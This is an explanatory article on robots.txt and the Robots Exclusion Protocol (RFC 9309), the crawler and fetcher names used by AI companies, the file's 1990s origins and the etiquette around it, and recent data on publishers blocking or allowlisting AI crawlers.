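# AI Web Crawlers, robots.txt and the Etiquette of Machine-Volume Access

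## What does a robots.txt file say, and who reads it?

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Crawlers are programs that request web pages automatically, usually by following links. Search engines run them to build their indexes. Companies that develop AI models run them to collect text for training and to find pages that a chatbot can cite, and their assistants also fetch single pages when a user's question calls for one. The rules for writing and reading the file, called the Robots Exclusion Protocol, began as an informal proposal by Martijn Koster in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published the protocol as RFC 9309 in 2022. The file cannot stop a program from requesting a page, so it works only when the program reads it and follows the rules that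 apply to its name.

### What a server learns from a request

A program requests a page by connecting to the web server and sending a short message. The message contains the page's path, such as /news/today.html, and a handful of headers, which are lines of text that describe the program. One header carries the program's user-agent name. A browser gives its name and version there. OpenAI's training crawler sends some browser-like boilerplate, then "GPTBot/1.4", then a link to a page about the crawler. The server also receives the IP address that the request came from, which it needs to send a reply. It responds with a three-digit status code (200 for success, 404 for a page that does not exist, a number in the 500s for a server failure) and, if the request succeeded, the page.

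A programmer can give a crawler any user-agent name. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, warns in its developer documentation that "any HTTP client can send any User-Agent string". A scraper can call itself Googlebot in the hope that the site lets Google's search crawler past its defences, or call itself Chrome to pass for a human reader.

A site owner can detect a false Googlebot by its IP address, because a program that forges its address never receives the reply. Google gives site owners three things to check: the user-agent header, the source address, and the hostname that a reverse DNS lookup (a query that turns an address back into a name) returns for that address. OpenAI publishes a separate list of addresses for each of its crawlers and fetchers, and Anthropic also publishes a list. If a request uses the name GPTBot but comes from an address outside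 OpenAI's list, the owner has good reason to treat it as an impostor.

Such a list doesn't help with a crawler that calls itself Chrome. AI browsing agents, which click and type through websites on a user's behalf, can also be hard to identify because they run inside real browsers. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that, in its case study, Cloudflare's bot detection identified only one of seven such agents. The study's own method, which uses differences in typing, scrolling and mouse movement, identified all seven. A robots.txt file can't use this kind of evidence. It addresses programs by name, so a rule for GPTBot applies only to a program that identifies itself as GPTBot.

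### How a crawler reads the file

*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the text of RFC 9309, explains how to read a robots.txt file in enough detail that two programmers working independently should agree on whether a crawler may access most pages. Koster's three co-authors all worked at Google. Like other IETF standards, the text uses "MUST" and "SHOULD" in capitals to mark what a program has to do to conform. There is no penalty for ignoring either word, and the introduction describes the rules more mildly, as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor".

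The file is always at /robots.txt, in lower case, at the top level of the site. It applies only to that host, so a file at example.com does not cover shop.example.com. Anthropic therefore tells owners who want to block its crawlers to repeat the rule on every subdomain.

The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by Allow and Disallow lines, which list paths. A crawler looks for its own name, ignoring case, and merges all the groups that carry it. If none do, it uses the group named "*". If there is no "*" group either, it may crawl any path. People who write these files easily overlook that a crawler with its own group ignores the "*" group.

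The crawler then compares the path of the page it plans to fetch with each rule in its group. A rule matches if the path begins with it, and matching is case-sensitive. "Disallow: /archive" therefore covers /archive/1998/report.html, but it also covers /archives-of-war.html, which the owner may not have intended. Ending the rule with a slash, as in "Disallow: /archive/", prevents this. Within a rule, "*" stands for any run of characters and "$" marks the end of the path. If several rules match, the crawler follows the longest one, whatever their order in the file. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule are equivalent, it should follow the Allow rule. The crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches.

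Take this short file:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/press/
```

Four requests then come out as follows.

| Crawler | Page | Group that applies | Longest matching rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | /archive/press/launch.html | GPTBot | Disallow: / | Stay out |
| ClaudeBot | /archive/1998/report.html | * | Disallow: /archive/ | Stay out |
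| ClaudeBot | /archive/press/launch.html | * | Allow: /archive/press/ | May fetch |
| OAI-SearchBot | /news/today.html | * | None | May fetch |

The exception for press releases does not apply to GPTBot, because GPTBot does not read the group that contains it. For ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, both rules in the "*" group match the press release, and the Allow rule applies because it is the longer match, at 15 characters to 9. OAI-SearchBot also belongs to OpenAI, but the GPTBot group does not apply to it because its name is different. One common mistake listed in specification.website's guide for site owners, *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, is to block GPTBot and assume that no OpenAI product can see the site any more.

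If a crawler can't get the file, what it may do next depends on why the request failed. If the server answers with a code in the 400s, typically 404 because the owner never wrote a file, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the server answers with a code in the 500s, or the network fails, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If the failure lasts a long time (the standard suggests 30 days as an example), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. This difference makes sense because an owner without a file has asked for no restrictions, whereas a failing server may have a file full of rules that the crawler can't see, and more requests could make the failure worse.

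The 400s include 403, the code for "forbidden". If a site answers every request from a crawler's addresses with a 403, including the request for robots.txt, the standard allows the crawler to fetch everything, even though the server will keep refusing it. If the site instead drops the connection without replying, the crawler must assume that it may fetch nothing. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its addresses "impedes our ability to read your robots.txt file" and so may not be a lasting opt-out.

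A crawler may keep a copy of the file instead of requesting it before each page, but it should not use the copy for more than 24 hours unless the file has become unreachable. A new rule may therefore take a day to take effect. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change. The standard also lets crawlers stop reading a long file after the first 500 kibibytes, which is far more than an ordinary file needs.

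### What the standard leaves out

Koster and colleagues write in the standard's introduction that "These rules are not a form of access authorization." Unlike a password page, robots.txt doesn't check who is requesting a page or withhold its content. For pages that need protection, they recommend real security measures such as HTTP authentication. They also note that anyone can read the file, so a Disallow line for a confidential folder reveals the folder's location.

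The standard also sets no limit on the number or speed of requests. Under the example file above, ClaudeBot could request the same press release a thousand times a minute without breaking a rule. Some owners add the line "Crawl-delay: 1" to ask for a pause between requests, but RFC 9309 does not define Crawl-delay, and each company decides whether to heed it. Anthropic supports it and calls it non-standard. Google says it aims to crawl as many pages per visit as it can without overwhelming the server. Owners who want it to slow down use the status codes their servers return rather than robots.txt. Google's *Changelog* for its crawling documentation records that in October 2026 the company added the Retry-After header, which a server uses to specify how long a client should wait, to its instructions for urgent cases.

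Adding an extension can also change which group of rules a crawler follows. Anthropic's documentation gives a two-line example, a User-agent line for ClaudeBot followed by a Crawl-delay of 1. An owner who pasted those lines at the end of the example file would slow ClaudeBot down but, on a strict reading of RFC 9309, would also open the whole archive to it. ClaudeBot would then follow only its own group, which has no Disallow line, and a group without rules allows everything.

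The gap that matters most for AI is that Allow and Disallow specify whether a crawler may fetch a page, but cannot specify what its operator may do with the page afterwards. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) summarises a September 2024 meeting at which the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, brought together AI companies, publishers and engineers to discuss the problem. Participants pointed out that a single crawl often serves several uses. Many search engine operators also train AI models, and many AI models are trained on pages that a third party collected. The best-known third-party crawler is CCBot, run by the non-profit Common Crawl. A site owner who blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot may still find the site's text in a training set.

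The workshop also discussed who can use the file to express their wishes. A site's administrator controls it, so a photographer or writer who posts on a large platform has no say unless the platform offers one. The file applies only to its own site, so when someone copies an article to another site, that site's file governs the copy.

### Training crawlers, search crawlers, fetchers and tokens

AI companies have partly made up for the missing vocabulary by giving programs with different purposes different names, so that an owner can refuse one use and accept another. A training crawler collects pages to train AI models. A search crawler builds an index that a search engine or AI answer service uses to find pages. A user-triggered fetcher requests a page when a person's question or task calls for it. A control token is a name that no crawler sends, but that an owner can write in robots.txt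 to govern what a company does with pages its crawlers fetch.

The crawler names below for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from the companies' 2026 documentation. Those for Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, and Meta were in use in 2025.

| Company | Training crawler | Search crawler | User-triggered fetcher | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | – |
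| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | – |
| Google | No separate name | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-GeminiNotebook and others | Google-Extended |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | – |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta-WebIndexer | Meta-ExternalFetcher | – |

The table leaves out some other programs. OpenAI's OAI-AdsBot checks pages that advertisers submit for ads in ChatGPT. GoogleOther is a general-purpose crawler that Google's product teams may use for tasks such as one-off crawls for internal research. Claude-Agent is Anthropic's name for browsers that it hosts and Claude operates to complete a user's task.

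The effect of a robots.txt block depends on which crawler the site owner names. Disallowing GPTBot signals that OpenAI should not train its foundation models on the site's content, and does not affect the site's place in ChatGPT's search. If the owner disallows OAI-SearchBot, the site drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, though it can still appear there as a bare link. Anthropic similarly warns of reduced visibility for sites that block Claude-SearchBot or Claude-User. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot signals that the site's future material should be excluded from its training data, which leaves open what happens to pages ClaudeBot collected earlier. Rules against user-triggered fetchers are the least certain to work. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to such programs and Google says it generally does not, but Anthropic lets owners use the file to block Claude-User.

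The crawler names are also less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI treats its settings as independent, but if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, the company may crawl once and use the result for both purposes. The site's owner then cannot tell from the crawler's name in the server logs what OpenAI will do with the page.

Google-Extended does not appear in server logs. Google explains that the token has no user-agent string of its own and that its existing crawlers do the fetching. The token controls whether Google may use the fetched pages to train future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and for the Gemini interface on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for developers. It also controls whether Google may use the pages for grounding in those products, which means giving a model content from the search index as it answers, to improve accuracy. A site that disallows Google-Extended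 stays in Google Search, and Google does not use the token as a ranking signal. The same crawlers fetch the same pages whether or not a site has refused. A server can block GPTBot or check its address, but it can't do either with a token, so the site's owner has to trust Google to respect the choice after the download.

Google-Extended also covers less than its name might suggest. It doesn't apply to the AI-written answers inside Google Search, which have a separate setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. That setting doesn't affect AI training. Google has also changed how it describes the token. In *An update on web publisher controls*, published when its chatbot was still called Bard, Google said the token let publishers choose whether their sites "help improve" its AI products. It made the description more specific in April 2025, after feedback from publishers, and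 in November 2026 it gave the token its own page explaining what it covers. This text is on Google's website, so it changed even for owners who kept the same two lines in their robots.txt files.

Nottingham and Krishnan report that AI companies adopted robots.txt without coordinating and treat it in considerably different ways. Publishers, they report, have to check each company's documentation to find out how to opt out, then keep watching for new companies and changed policies. A shared name for refusing AI training would reduce that work. Anthropic began to recognise one on 30 October 2026, Google plans to support it and, according to Search Engine World, so does OpenAI. For now, the lists of crawlers and fetchers keep growing. Google added Google-Agent in March 2026, renamed its NotebookLM fetcher in July, and in November documented a batch of crawlers and fetchers that had already been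 visiting sites.

Only about 13% of 668,523 websites had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers in a September 2026 sample, according to specification.website. The sample came from the HTTP Archive, a project that regularly records how websites are built. Owners who have written such rules need to revisit them, because a crawler with a new name follows the "*" group until someone adds a group for it. The sample file on specification.website disallows ClaudeBot, CCBot and Google-Extended by name, but its "*" group allows everything.

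## Why did crawlers obey a file that nobody enforced?

Robots.txt dates from a time when one badly written crawler could take down a website. In 1993 programmers were starting to write crawlers, which they called robots, to count web servers, check for dead links or build searchable indexes. Some robots requested pages faster than a server could supply them, or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others got stuck in endless script-generated pages, or followed links that triggered an action, such as casting a vote. Martijn Koster, a software engineer at the British company Nexor, ran a server that robots visited regularly. *Robots in the Web* (Koster, 1995) reports that it crashed the week he was writing, after a robot made 170 rapid requests in a row.

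At first, site owners mostly wanted to know who was visiting. In July 1993 Steve Putz of the research centre Xerox PARC posted *WWW robots should be identified* (Putz, 1993) to www-talk, a mailing list for the web's early developers. He asked anyone running a robot to publish its IP address so that he could identify its requests in his server statistics.

### Koster's code of manners

Koster (1993), in *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, asked for a good deal more than an address. He went on adding to the document after 1993, and it grew to cover everything from the decision to write a robot to the use of its results. He grouped his advice under six headings:

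- Reconsider. Robots strain networks and servers all over the world, so a programmer should first ask whether the purpose justifies one and whether another robot has already collected the data.
- Be accountable. A robot should send its own name in the User-agent header and its operator's email address in another header, called From. The operator should announce the robot publicly before running it, warn the administrator if it will visit only one site or a few, and stay at hand while it runs.
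- Test locally. Programmers should try a robot out on their own servers, then do a small run and estimate how the results would scale up.
- Don't hog resources. One page a minute is a lot better than one a second, Koster wrote, and one every five minutes is better still. A robot should skip files it can't use, remember where it has been and leave search forms alone. He thought that even one run every two months was probably too many.
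- Stay with it. The operator should keep logs, be able to stop the robot or make it skip a site, and answer complaints quickly. If someone objects, the operator should keep the robot away from that site, without a lecture on the value of the project and without looking for a way around the owner's barriers.
- Share results. A robot uses other people's resources, so its operator should publish the raw data or a searchable database, and report broken links to the sites that contain them.

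Koster mentioned the exclusion file under the fifth heading, in his advice on people who object to a robot. The file let a site owner object once, in advance, to every robot that read it. It didn't cover most of the other guidelines, so an operator whose robot obeyed the file could still hide their address and keep the results private.

### From a mailing list to a consensus

Koster's *Important* (1994), posted to the www-talk mailing list on 25 February 1994, announced a web page with his guidelines, a list of all known robots and a "proposed standard" for telling robots which parts of a server to avoid. He called the standard a partial solution. Its main attraction was that it required no changes to servers, browsers or the web's protocols. He asked subscribers not to restart their argument over whether robots were good or bad, and reported that the major robot writers were already in favour.

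Robot authors and other interested people settled the details on a separate mailing list, where they also shortened the file's name. It was originally RobotsNotWanted.txt, according to *Robots.txt*, a history of the file reposted on an Australian mailing list. By 30 June 1994 the list had reached a consensus, which Koster wrote up in The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994). He wrote that no standards body backed it, no company owned it, and it was "not enforced by anybody". He described it as a common facility that most robot authors were offering to the web community. Three days later, Koster (1994) told www-talk in *ANNOUNCE* that most robots in operation already used the file or soon would.

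Robot authors lost very little by agreeing to obey the file. A robot could read a site's rules with a single request, and the pages it had to skip were often of no use to it. Koster's first example excluded two directories and a single page. He labelled one directory an infinite virtual space and noted that the contents of the other would soon disappear. Such rules were more a warning than a restriction, since a robot that ignored them would have filled its index with junk.

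### Pressure from people who knew one another

Some rules did inconvenience robot operators, particularly the unwritten ones about speed. The mailing lists mattered here because operators who misbehaved had to answer to people they knew. In October 1994 Nick Arnett told www-talk that he planned to index other people's sites for a web conference and that his spider would hit their servers "fairly hard". Roy Fielding, who was helping to write the web's core protocol, called this irresponsible and said the spider should wait at least 15 to 30 seconds between requests. Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, added that his own company had indexed 10,000 documents without visiting any site more than once a minute, and that programming this had taken only a few hours. He pointed Arnett to Koster's guidelines and warned that people who blatantly disregarded them would not be popular.

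Koster also named offenders. In his guidelines he complained of a robot at one British address that sent neither a name nor a contact address, and he later noted that it had improved. In 1995 he described compliance with the exclusion standard as voluntary but subject to "considerable public pressure", which he thought his public list of active robots increased. He worried most about robots that ordinary users could run from their own browsers, because there would be too many users to persuade and some would abuse the tool "through ignorance or arrogance". He and others had talked at least some authors out of releasing such programs.

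*Order without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, describes a similar kind of order. The ranchers settled most disputes over stray cattle by neighbourly custom and paid little attention to the law. Ellickson argued that such norms arise in close-knit groups, whose members hear how the others have behaved and can respond in kind. The people who wrote web robots in 1994 were such a group. Ten years later, search companies and site owners were mostly strangers to each other, so neighbourly pressure can explain why the custom began but not why it lasted.

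### A repeated exchange

Search engines and websites had a commercial reason to cooperate. According to Search Engine Land's *Robots.txt Celebrates 20 Years Of Blocking Search Engines* (2014), the early search engines WebCrawler, Lycos and AltaVista all adopted the file quickly. They needed pages to index and had to come back for new versions. An early O'Reilly book on web programming explained that many site administrators welcomed robots because they had no other way to get into search engines and attract customers.

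A calculation with invented numbers shows why a search engine in this position would obey. Suppose that access to a site's open pages is worth 10 units a month to the engine, and that it values each month at 90% of the month before. Future access is then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. Suppose also that taking the pages behind a Disallow line would bring a one-time gain of 30, and that an owner who caught the engine would shut it out for good. If the owner is certain to notice, the engine would lose 90 to gain 30, so it does better to obey. More generally, it does better to obey as long as the value of future access, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from ignoring the refusal.

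| Crawler | Gain from ignoring the refusal | Value of future access | Chance of being caught | Expected loss | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine using its own name | 30 | 90 | 100% | 90 | Obey |
| Same engine posing as a browser | 30 | 90 | 20% | 18 | Ignore |
| Crawler with little reason to return | 30 | 18 | 100% | 18 | Ignore |
| Crawler already barred from the whole site | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 | Ignore |
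| Search engine refused only useless pages | 0 | 90 | 100% | 90 | Obey |

The large search engines crawled under their own names, from addresses that site owners could check and block, and they expected to keep coming back for years. Owners had a reason to let them in as long as search listings brought readers, a benefit that AI companies would later put in doubt.

The calculation is less convincing for a very large engine and a very small site. Google would hardly have noticed the loss of one site, but a site that blocked Google would have lost its search visitors. An owner's threat to block Google was therefore weak unless many owners acted together or the press took an interest. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, gave Big Think the simpler explanation that the file was just a polite request, which the major search engines respected because that was "the right thing to do".

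When obeying a site's robots.txt file meant giving up very little, it is hard to tell whether a crawler's operator did so out of courtesy or self-interest. The two motives are easier to separate in cases where the operator would have had to give up something significant.

### Exceptions before AI

*The Ethicality of Web Crawlers* (Sun, Councill and Giles, 2010) provides the best early measurement of whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt. The researchers built trap websites, each with a different robots.txt file, and recorded what visiting crawlers did. They estimated that a crawler had about a 1% chance of violating a plain Disallow rule and a nearly 7% chance of violating Crawl-delay, the unofficial request to pause between visits. They also examined a month of logs from four ordinary websites. No crawler visits broke the rules on one site, while between 6% and 11% of crawler visits to the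 other three violated or misread the file.

Most commercial crawlers scored well, and some of the failures were harmless. Googlebot ignored Crawl-delay, for instance, but left longer gaps between its visits than the owners had requested. The paper suggests that Google may have trusted its own policy more than the site owner's. Disguise was already common. One day's log from the academic search engine CiteSeer included 46 crawlers that called themselves Googlebot but did not come from Google's addresses.

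New search companies had more to gain from breaking the rules. In August 2012 the Chinese company Qihoo 360 launched a search engine that ignored its rival Baidu's robots.txt file and used Baidu's content. Public criticism did not settle the dispute. TechZone360 (2012) reported that in November twelve Chinese search operators, including both companies, signed an agreement to follow the protocol, with ministry officials present. Baidu also sued. According to China Daily (2014), a Beijing court found that Qihoo 360 had violated the protocol and awarded Baidu 700,000 yuan, less than 1% of the 100 million it had sought.

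Many web developers admitted Googlebot and blocked every other crawler by default, so other newcomers were shut out before they had done anything wrong. A crawler that is already banned has little reason to obey the file, since the site owner has no access left to take away. *The googlebot monopoly* says these developers probably did not mean to hurt competing search engines, but it reports hearsay that some competitors ignored such files. Intoli's *Analyzing One Million robots.txt Files* recounts that Apple adopted a compromise in January 2017. Its crawler would fetch whatever a site allowed Googlebot to fetch, unless the file refused Applebot by name.

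The Internet Archive moved away from robots.txt mainly because the file was hiding old pages from the public, and competition had little to do with it. The Archive is a non-profit library that keeps old copies of web pages and shows them through its Wayback Machine. For years it used a site's current robots.txt file to decide whether the public could see older copies. If a business closed and the next owner of its domain used the file to block crawlers, the old site disappeared from view too. In *Robots.txt meant for search engines don’t work well for web archives* (2017), the Archive said it received complaints about such cases almost every day. It had stopped consulting the file on US government and military sites a few months earlier, had seen no problems, and now planned to do the same more widely. Owners could still ask for removal by email.

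Brewster Kahle, the Archive's founder, has since argued that many files no longer expressed what the site's owners wanted. Kahle (2025), in *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, described a rule that kept crawlers away from public-domain material on the Library of Congress website. He wrote that the rule did not reflect the library's policy, but that a deputy librarian had tried and failed to have it removed. In a comment under the Archive's 2017 post, the maintainer of tools.ietf.org, a site that ran on donated hardware, described a similar mismatch. He used robots.txt to protect pages that took a lot of computing power to generate, but would have been perfectly happy for a slow, well-behaved crawler to copy them all.

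Some archivists criticized the decision. inkdroid (2017), a web archivist's blog, called it a step backwards and described robots.txt as an imperfect but "much needed part of a conversation" between publishers and archives. An earlier archivists' policy had treated the file as a way for owners to remove their material themselves. Owners who must write to each archive separately lose the convenience that made the 1994 file worth adopting, and many will never know which archives hold their pages. The Archive could have fixed the problem of abandoned domains more narrowly by applying the file as it stood on the day of each crawl, as several commenters on its post suggested.

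### A standard after 28 years

Koster had wanted a formal standard much earlier. In *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* (1996), he recommended that any future version go through a standards body, either the IETF or the World Wide Web Consortium. Late that year he drafted *RFC, draft 1*, a "more rigid specification" of the 1994 rules, but it never became a standard. Programmers continued to decide for themselves how to handle cases the rules didn't cover.

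Google took the project up again in July 2019. Its *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) announced that the company had worked with Koster, site owners and other search engines on a draft for the IETF. About half a billion websites relied on the protocol by then, and Google argued that its ambiguities made rules hard to write correctly. The draft's additions included the rules on file size, old copies and failing servers. The IETF published the result in September 2022 as RFC 9309, a proposed standard.

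Google presented the draft as leaving the 1994 rules unchanged and defining the cases they had left open. That description fits the 1994 text, which had no Allow lines and no instructions for error codes, but Koster's 1996 draft covered both. It required a crawler to follow the first rule that matched a page, and to stay off the whole site if the server answered its request for robots.txt with a 403 ("forbidden"). Sun, Councill and Giles used the 1996 rules in their 2010 experiment, where Googlebot did neither, and they counted both as violations or misreadings. RFC 9309 made the largest search company's practice the standard on both points by applying the longest matching rule and allowing crawling after a 403. In both test cases, this gave crawlers more access than the 1996 draft did.

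The standard did not include the customs on how fast crawlers should make requests. In 1996 Koster still described waiting at least 30 seconds between requests as accepted practice, but noted that this was too fast for some sites and too slow for others.

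## Why did publishers begin to block AI crawlers?

Search engines that crawled news sites sent them readers in return. AI companies that crawled the same sites for training data offered nothing similar, because a model trained on an article can answer questions about its subject without linking to it. Site owners started blocking these crawlers in large numbers as soon as they had a crawler name to list in robots.txt. OpenAI released GPTBot on 7 August 2023 with instructions for blocking it, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, counted almost 125,000 sites with rules for GPTBot that month and 578,000 by November.

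*Web Data Increasingly Off Limits* summarises a study of the websites that supply AI training data. Among the sites that supplied the most text, robots.txt files restricted less than 3% of the text in April 2023 and about 28% a year later. The increase was larger for news sites in that group, from 3% to 45%.

This first wave of blocking was more likely a response to AI companies not paying for content than to lost search traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that visits from search held steady until May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its results. Most of the publishers they studied had blocked AI crawlers by then. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at the Telegraph, complains in BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* (2025) that AI companies won't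 pay for the content they train on and that there is "almost no value exchange".

After May 2024, falling traffic gave publishers a second reason to block AI crawlers. Zhao and Berman record falls in both search referrals and direct visits. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports that Google sent 15% fewer readers to Cloudflare's news customers in April 2025 than in January, while Google was extending its AI Overviews summaries to more countries. The timing is consistent with the summaries reducing traffic, but Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, and neither source isolates the summaries' effect.

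### Pages taken for each reader sent

In July 2025 Cloudflare began publishing a measure of this imbalance called the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages that a company's programs fetch for every visitor the company sends back. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, Cloudflare counts the requests for HTML pages from all of a company's crawlers and fetchers, then divides by the number of page requests whose Referer header names one of that company's sites. A browser usually sends this header when someone clicks a link, to tell the server where the link was.

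The newest ratios on Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service, cover 1 to 30 October 2026. *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), by SEOmator, which sells search-optimisation tools, takes them directly from Radar's data feed. The last column below applies each October ratio to 100,000 pages fetched from a site.

| Company | Pages per visitor, January 2025 | Pages per visitor, October 2026 | Visitors in return for 100,000 pages |
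|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 55 | 4,049 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 782 | 128 |
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 484 | 207 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 39 | 2,564 |
| Google | 3.8 | 3.8 | 26,316 |

For Perplexity, 100,000 divided by 4,049 gives about 25 visitors. Google would have sent the same site more than a thousand times as many. Radar recorded no visitors from the French company Mistral between August and October.

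The ratios can change quickly. Anthropic's was still 47,778 in January 2026. The company had added web search with clickable citations to Claude in 2025, and SEOmator attributes the later fall to the readers those citations sent to websites. Lighter crawling probably helped too, since ClaudeBot made 11.8% of all crawler requests in October, down from 19.5% in July. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals.

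Cloudflare undercounts the visitors that AI companies send to websites because it relies on the Referer header, which Claude's app doesn't send. Cloudflare believes that other companies' apps don't send it either. OpenAI's ratio of crawls to referred visits is especially doubtful for October. It more than doubled in a month, mostly because ChatGPT's links stopped passing on the header. ChatGPT also adds a tag to the links it shows, and on SEOmator's own site, tagged visits rose by 48% from September to October, while visits with the header almost disappeared.

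The ratio also combines programs with different jobs. A training crawler can't send readers to a site, so a company that trains heavily will score badly even if its search product links generously. Google's figure is also hard to interpret because Cloudflare's numbers differ. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said in May 2025 that in a decade Google had gone from crawling two pages for each visitor it sent to crawling fifteen. Radar's monthly figure reached 22.5 that April but fell back to 5.4 by July, and PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has never reconciled the two sets of numbers.

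Publishers also pay to serve the crawlers, since every request uses bandwidth and processing time. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has argued that more than half the time, bots it considers legitimate are re-fetching pages that haven't changed. PatronView, a database for researching donors, blocked Amazon's crawler after recording about 117,000 requests a day from it. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, says the savings from refusing hundreds of bots can almost cover the fee charged by the company that blocks them. The average site has less to save, because AI bots made 6.3% of the requests that Cloudflare classified in October 2026, compared with 35% from people.

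### Who blocks, and whom

BuzzStream, a public relations software company, checked the robots.txt files of the 50 most visited news sites in the UK and the 50 most visited in the US, almost 100 sites after removing duplicates. Tobitt (2026) published the results that January in *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites*. About 79% of the sites blocked at least one training crawler, and 71% blocked at least one "retrieval" crawler, BuzzStream's label for OAI-SearchBot and three other programs that fetch pages for live answers. The BBC, The New York Times and AP News blocked all eleven AI crawlers on BuzzStream's list, while Fox News, The Independent and Politico blocked none. Two years earlier, 61 of 106 large UK and US news sites had blocked at least one AI crawler.

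The 71% figure probably overstates how many publishers want to stay out of AI answers. Much of it comes from Claude-Web, which 66% of the sites blocked. None of Anthropic's current crawlers uses that name, so many of these rules may be left over from old lists. No other retrieval crawler on BuzzStream's list was blocked by more than 49% of the sites.

FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy, found a clearer preference when it collected the files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. The table compares the two studies. Some of the FT Strategies percentages come from *Proibido treinar, permitido citar. A estratégia de 70 publishers face à IA* (2026), an account of the analysis in the Portuguese newspaper ECO.

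| Name in robots.txt | Purpose | BuzzStream: share blocking | FT Strategies: share fully blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Public archive, widely used for training | 75% | 69% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 69% | 57% |
| GPTBot | Training | 62% | 56% |
| PerplexityBot | Search | 67% | 51% |
| Google-Extended | Control token for Gemini | 46% | 47% |
| OAI-SearchBot | Search | 49% | 23% |
| Googlebot | Search, including AI summaries | Not studied | 0% |

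FT Strategies used a different sample and counted only full blocks in these figures, so its lower numbers don't show that publishers eased their restrictions. Within its sample, 23 of the 70 publishers blocked GPTBot but left OAI-SearchBot at least some access, a pattern FT Strategies calls the market's emerging default. PerplexityBot is an exception, since half of the publishers block it even though Perplexity says it doesn't use the crawler for training.

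A publisher may block a company's crawler even when it has a deal with that company. El País blocks PerplexityBot although its owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with Perplexity. A publisher can supply articles to a paying partner through a private feed while blocking the partner's public crawler.

Smaller news sites block much less. *The Protocol Gap: South Africa*, which the Journalism Relay Project and two partners published in September 2026, covers 263 South African news sites. The news site Daily Maverick reports that 74.1% of them had a robots.txt file but only 30.4% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 29.7% in December 2025. Large, well-resourced publishers did most of the blocking, while community, vernacular and independent outlets remained almost entirely open to AI crawlers. In Brazil, Commbox's *The Protocol Gap* found that only 7.2% of news sites blocked at least one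 AI crawler in November 2025, although 75% had a robots.txt file.

Some of the gap between these countries and the UK or US must come from the choice of sites. Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate* compares the South African figure with the rate among top-tier publishers in richer countries, and BuzzStream also looked only at the biggest sites. But the inequality within South Africa doesn't depend on that comparison. Robots.txt allows whatever it does not forbid, so to block crawlers an outlet must know about them and have someone to write the rules. The Press Council of South Africa's *Commission seeks ‘win-win solutions’ for news market* (2025) lists this opt-out design among the reasons most of the country's media had not blocked crawlers, along with lack of awareness and reliance on search traffic from Google and Microsoft.

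Website owners in general are also becoming more selective. TechnologyChecker's *We Analyzed robots.txt Across Cloudflare's Network* (2026) tracks a sample of about 4,000 robots.txt files from popular domains. The share that blocked GPTBot completely rose from 8.1% in January 2026 to 12.2% in August. The share fell in September, but TechnologyChecker thinks the sample changed rather than the rules. The share of files with an Allow rule for GPTBot tripled in a year, to 7.7%.

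### From blocklists to allowlists

Several large publishers now use an allowlist, which names the crawlers they admit and refuses all others, instead of trying to block each new crawler by name. Digiday reports that The Atlantic switched in late 2025, People Inc. in early 2026, and Reuters and Time in May 2026. In November, Deck (2026) reported in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that the Journal had done the same.

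An allowlist takes only a few lines in robots.txt, as in this invented example:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /account/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

Googlebot and OAI-SearchBot may fetch everything except the account pages. The second group is a request for all other crawlers, including future ones, to stay out.

With the change, People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 user agents to more than 30,000, according to Lindsay Van Kirk, its senior vice president of innovation. The company now blocks any program missing from the list, whatever its purpose. When it made the switch, it broke its own email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that the email services check links before they publish.

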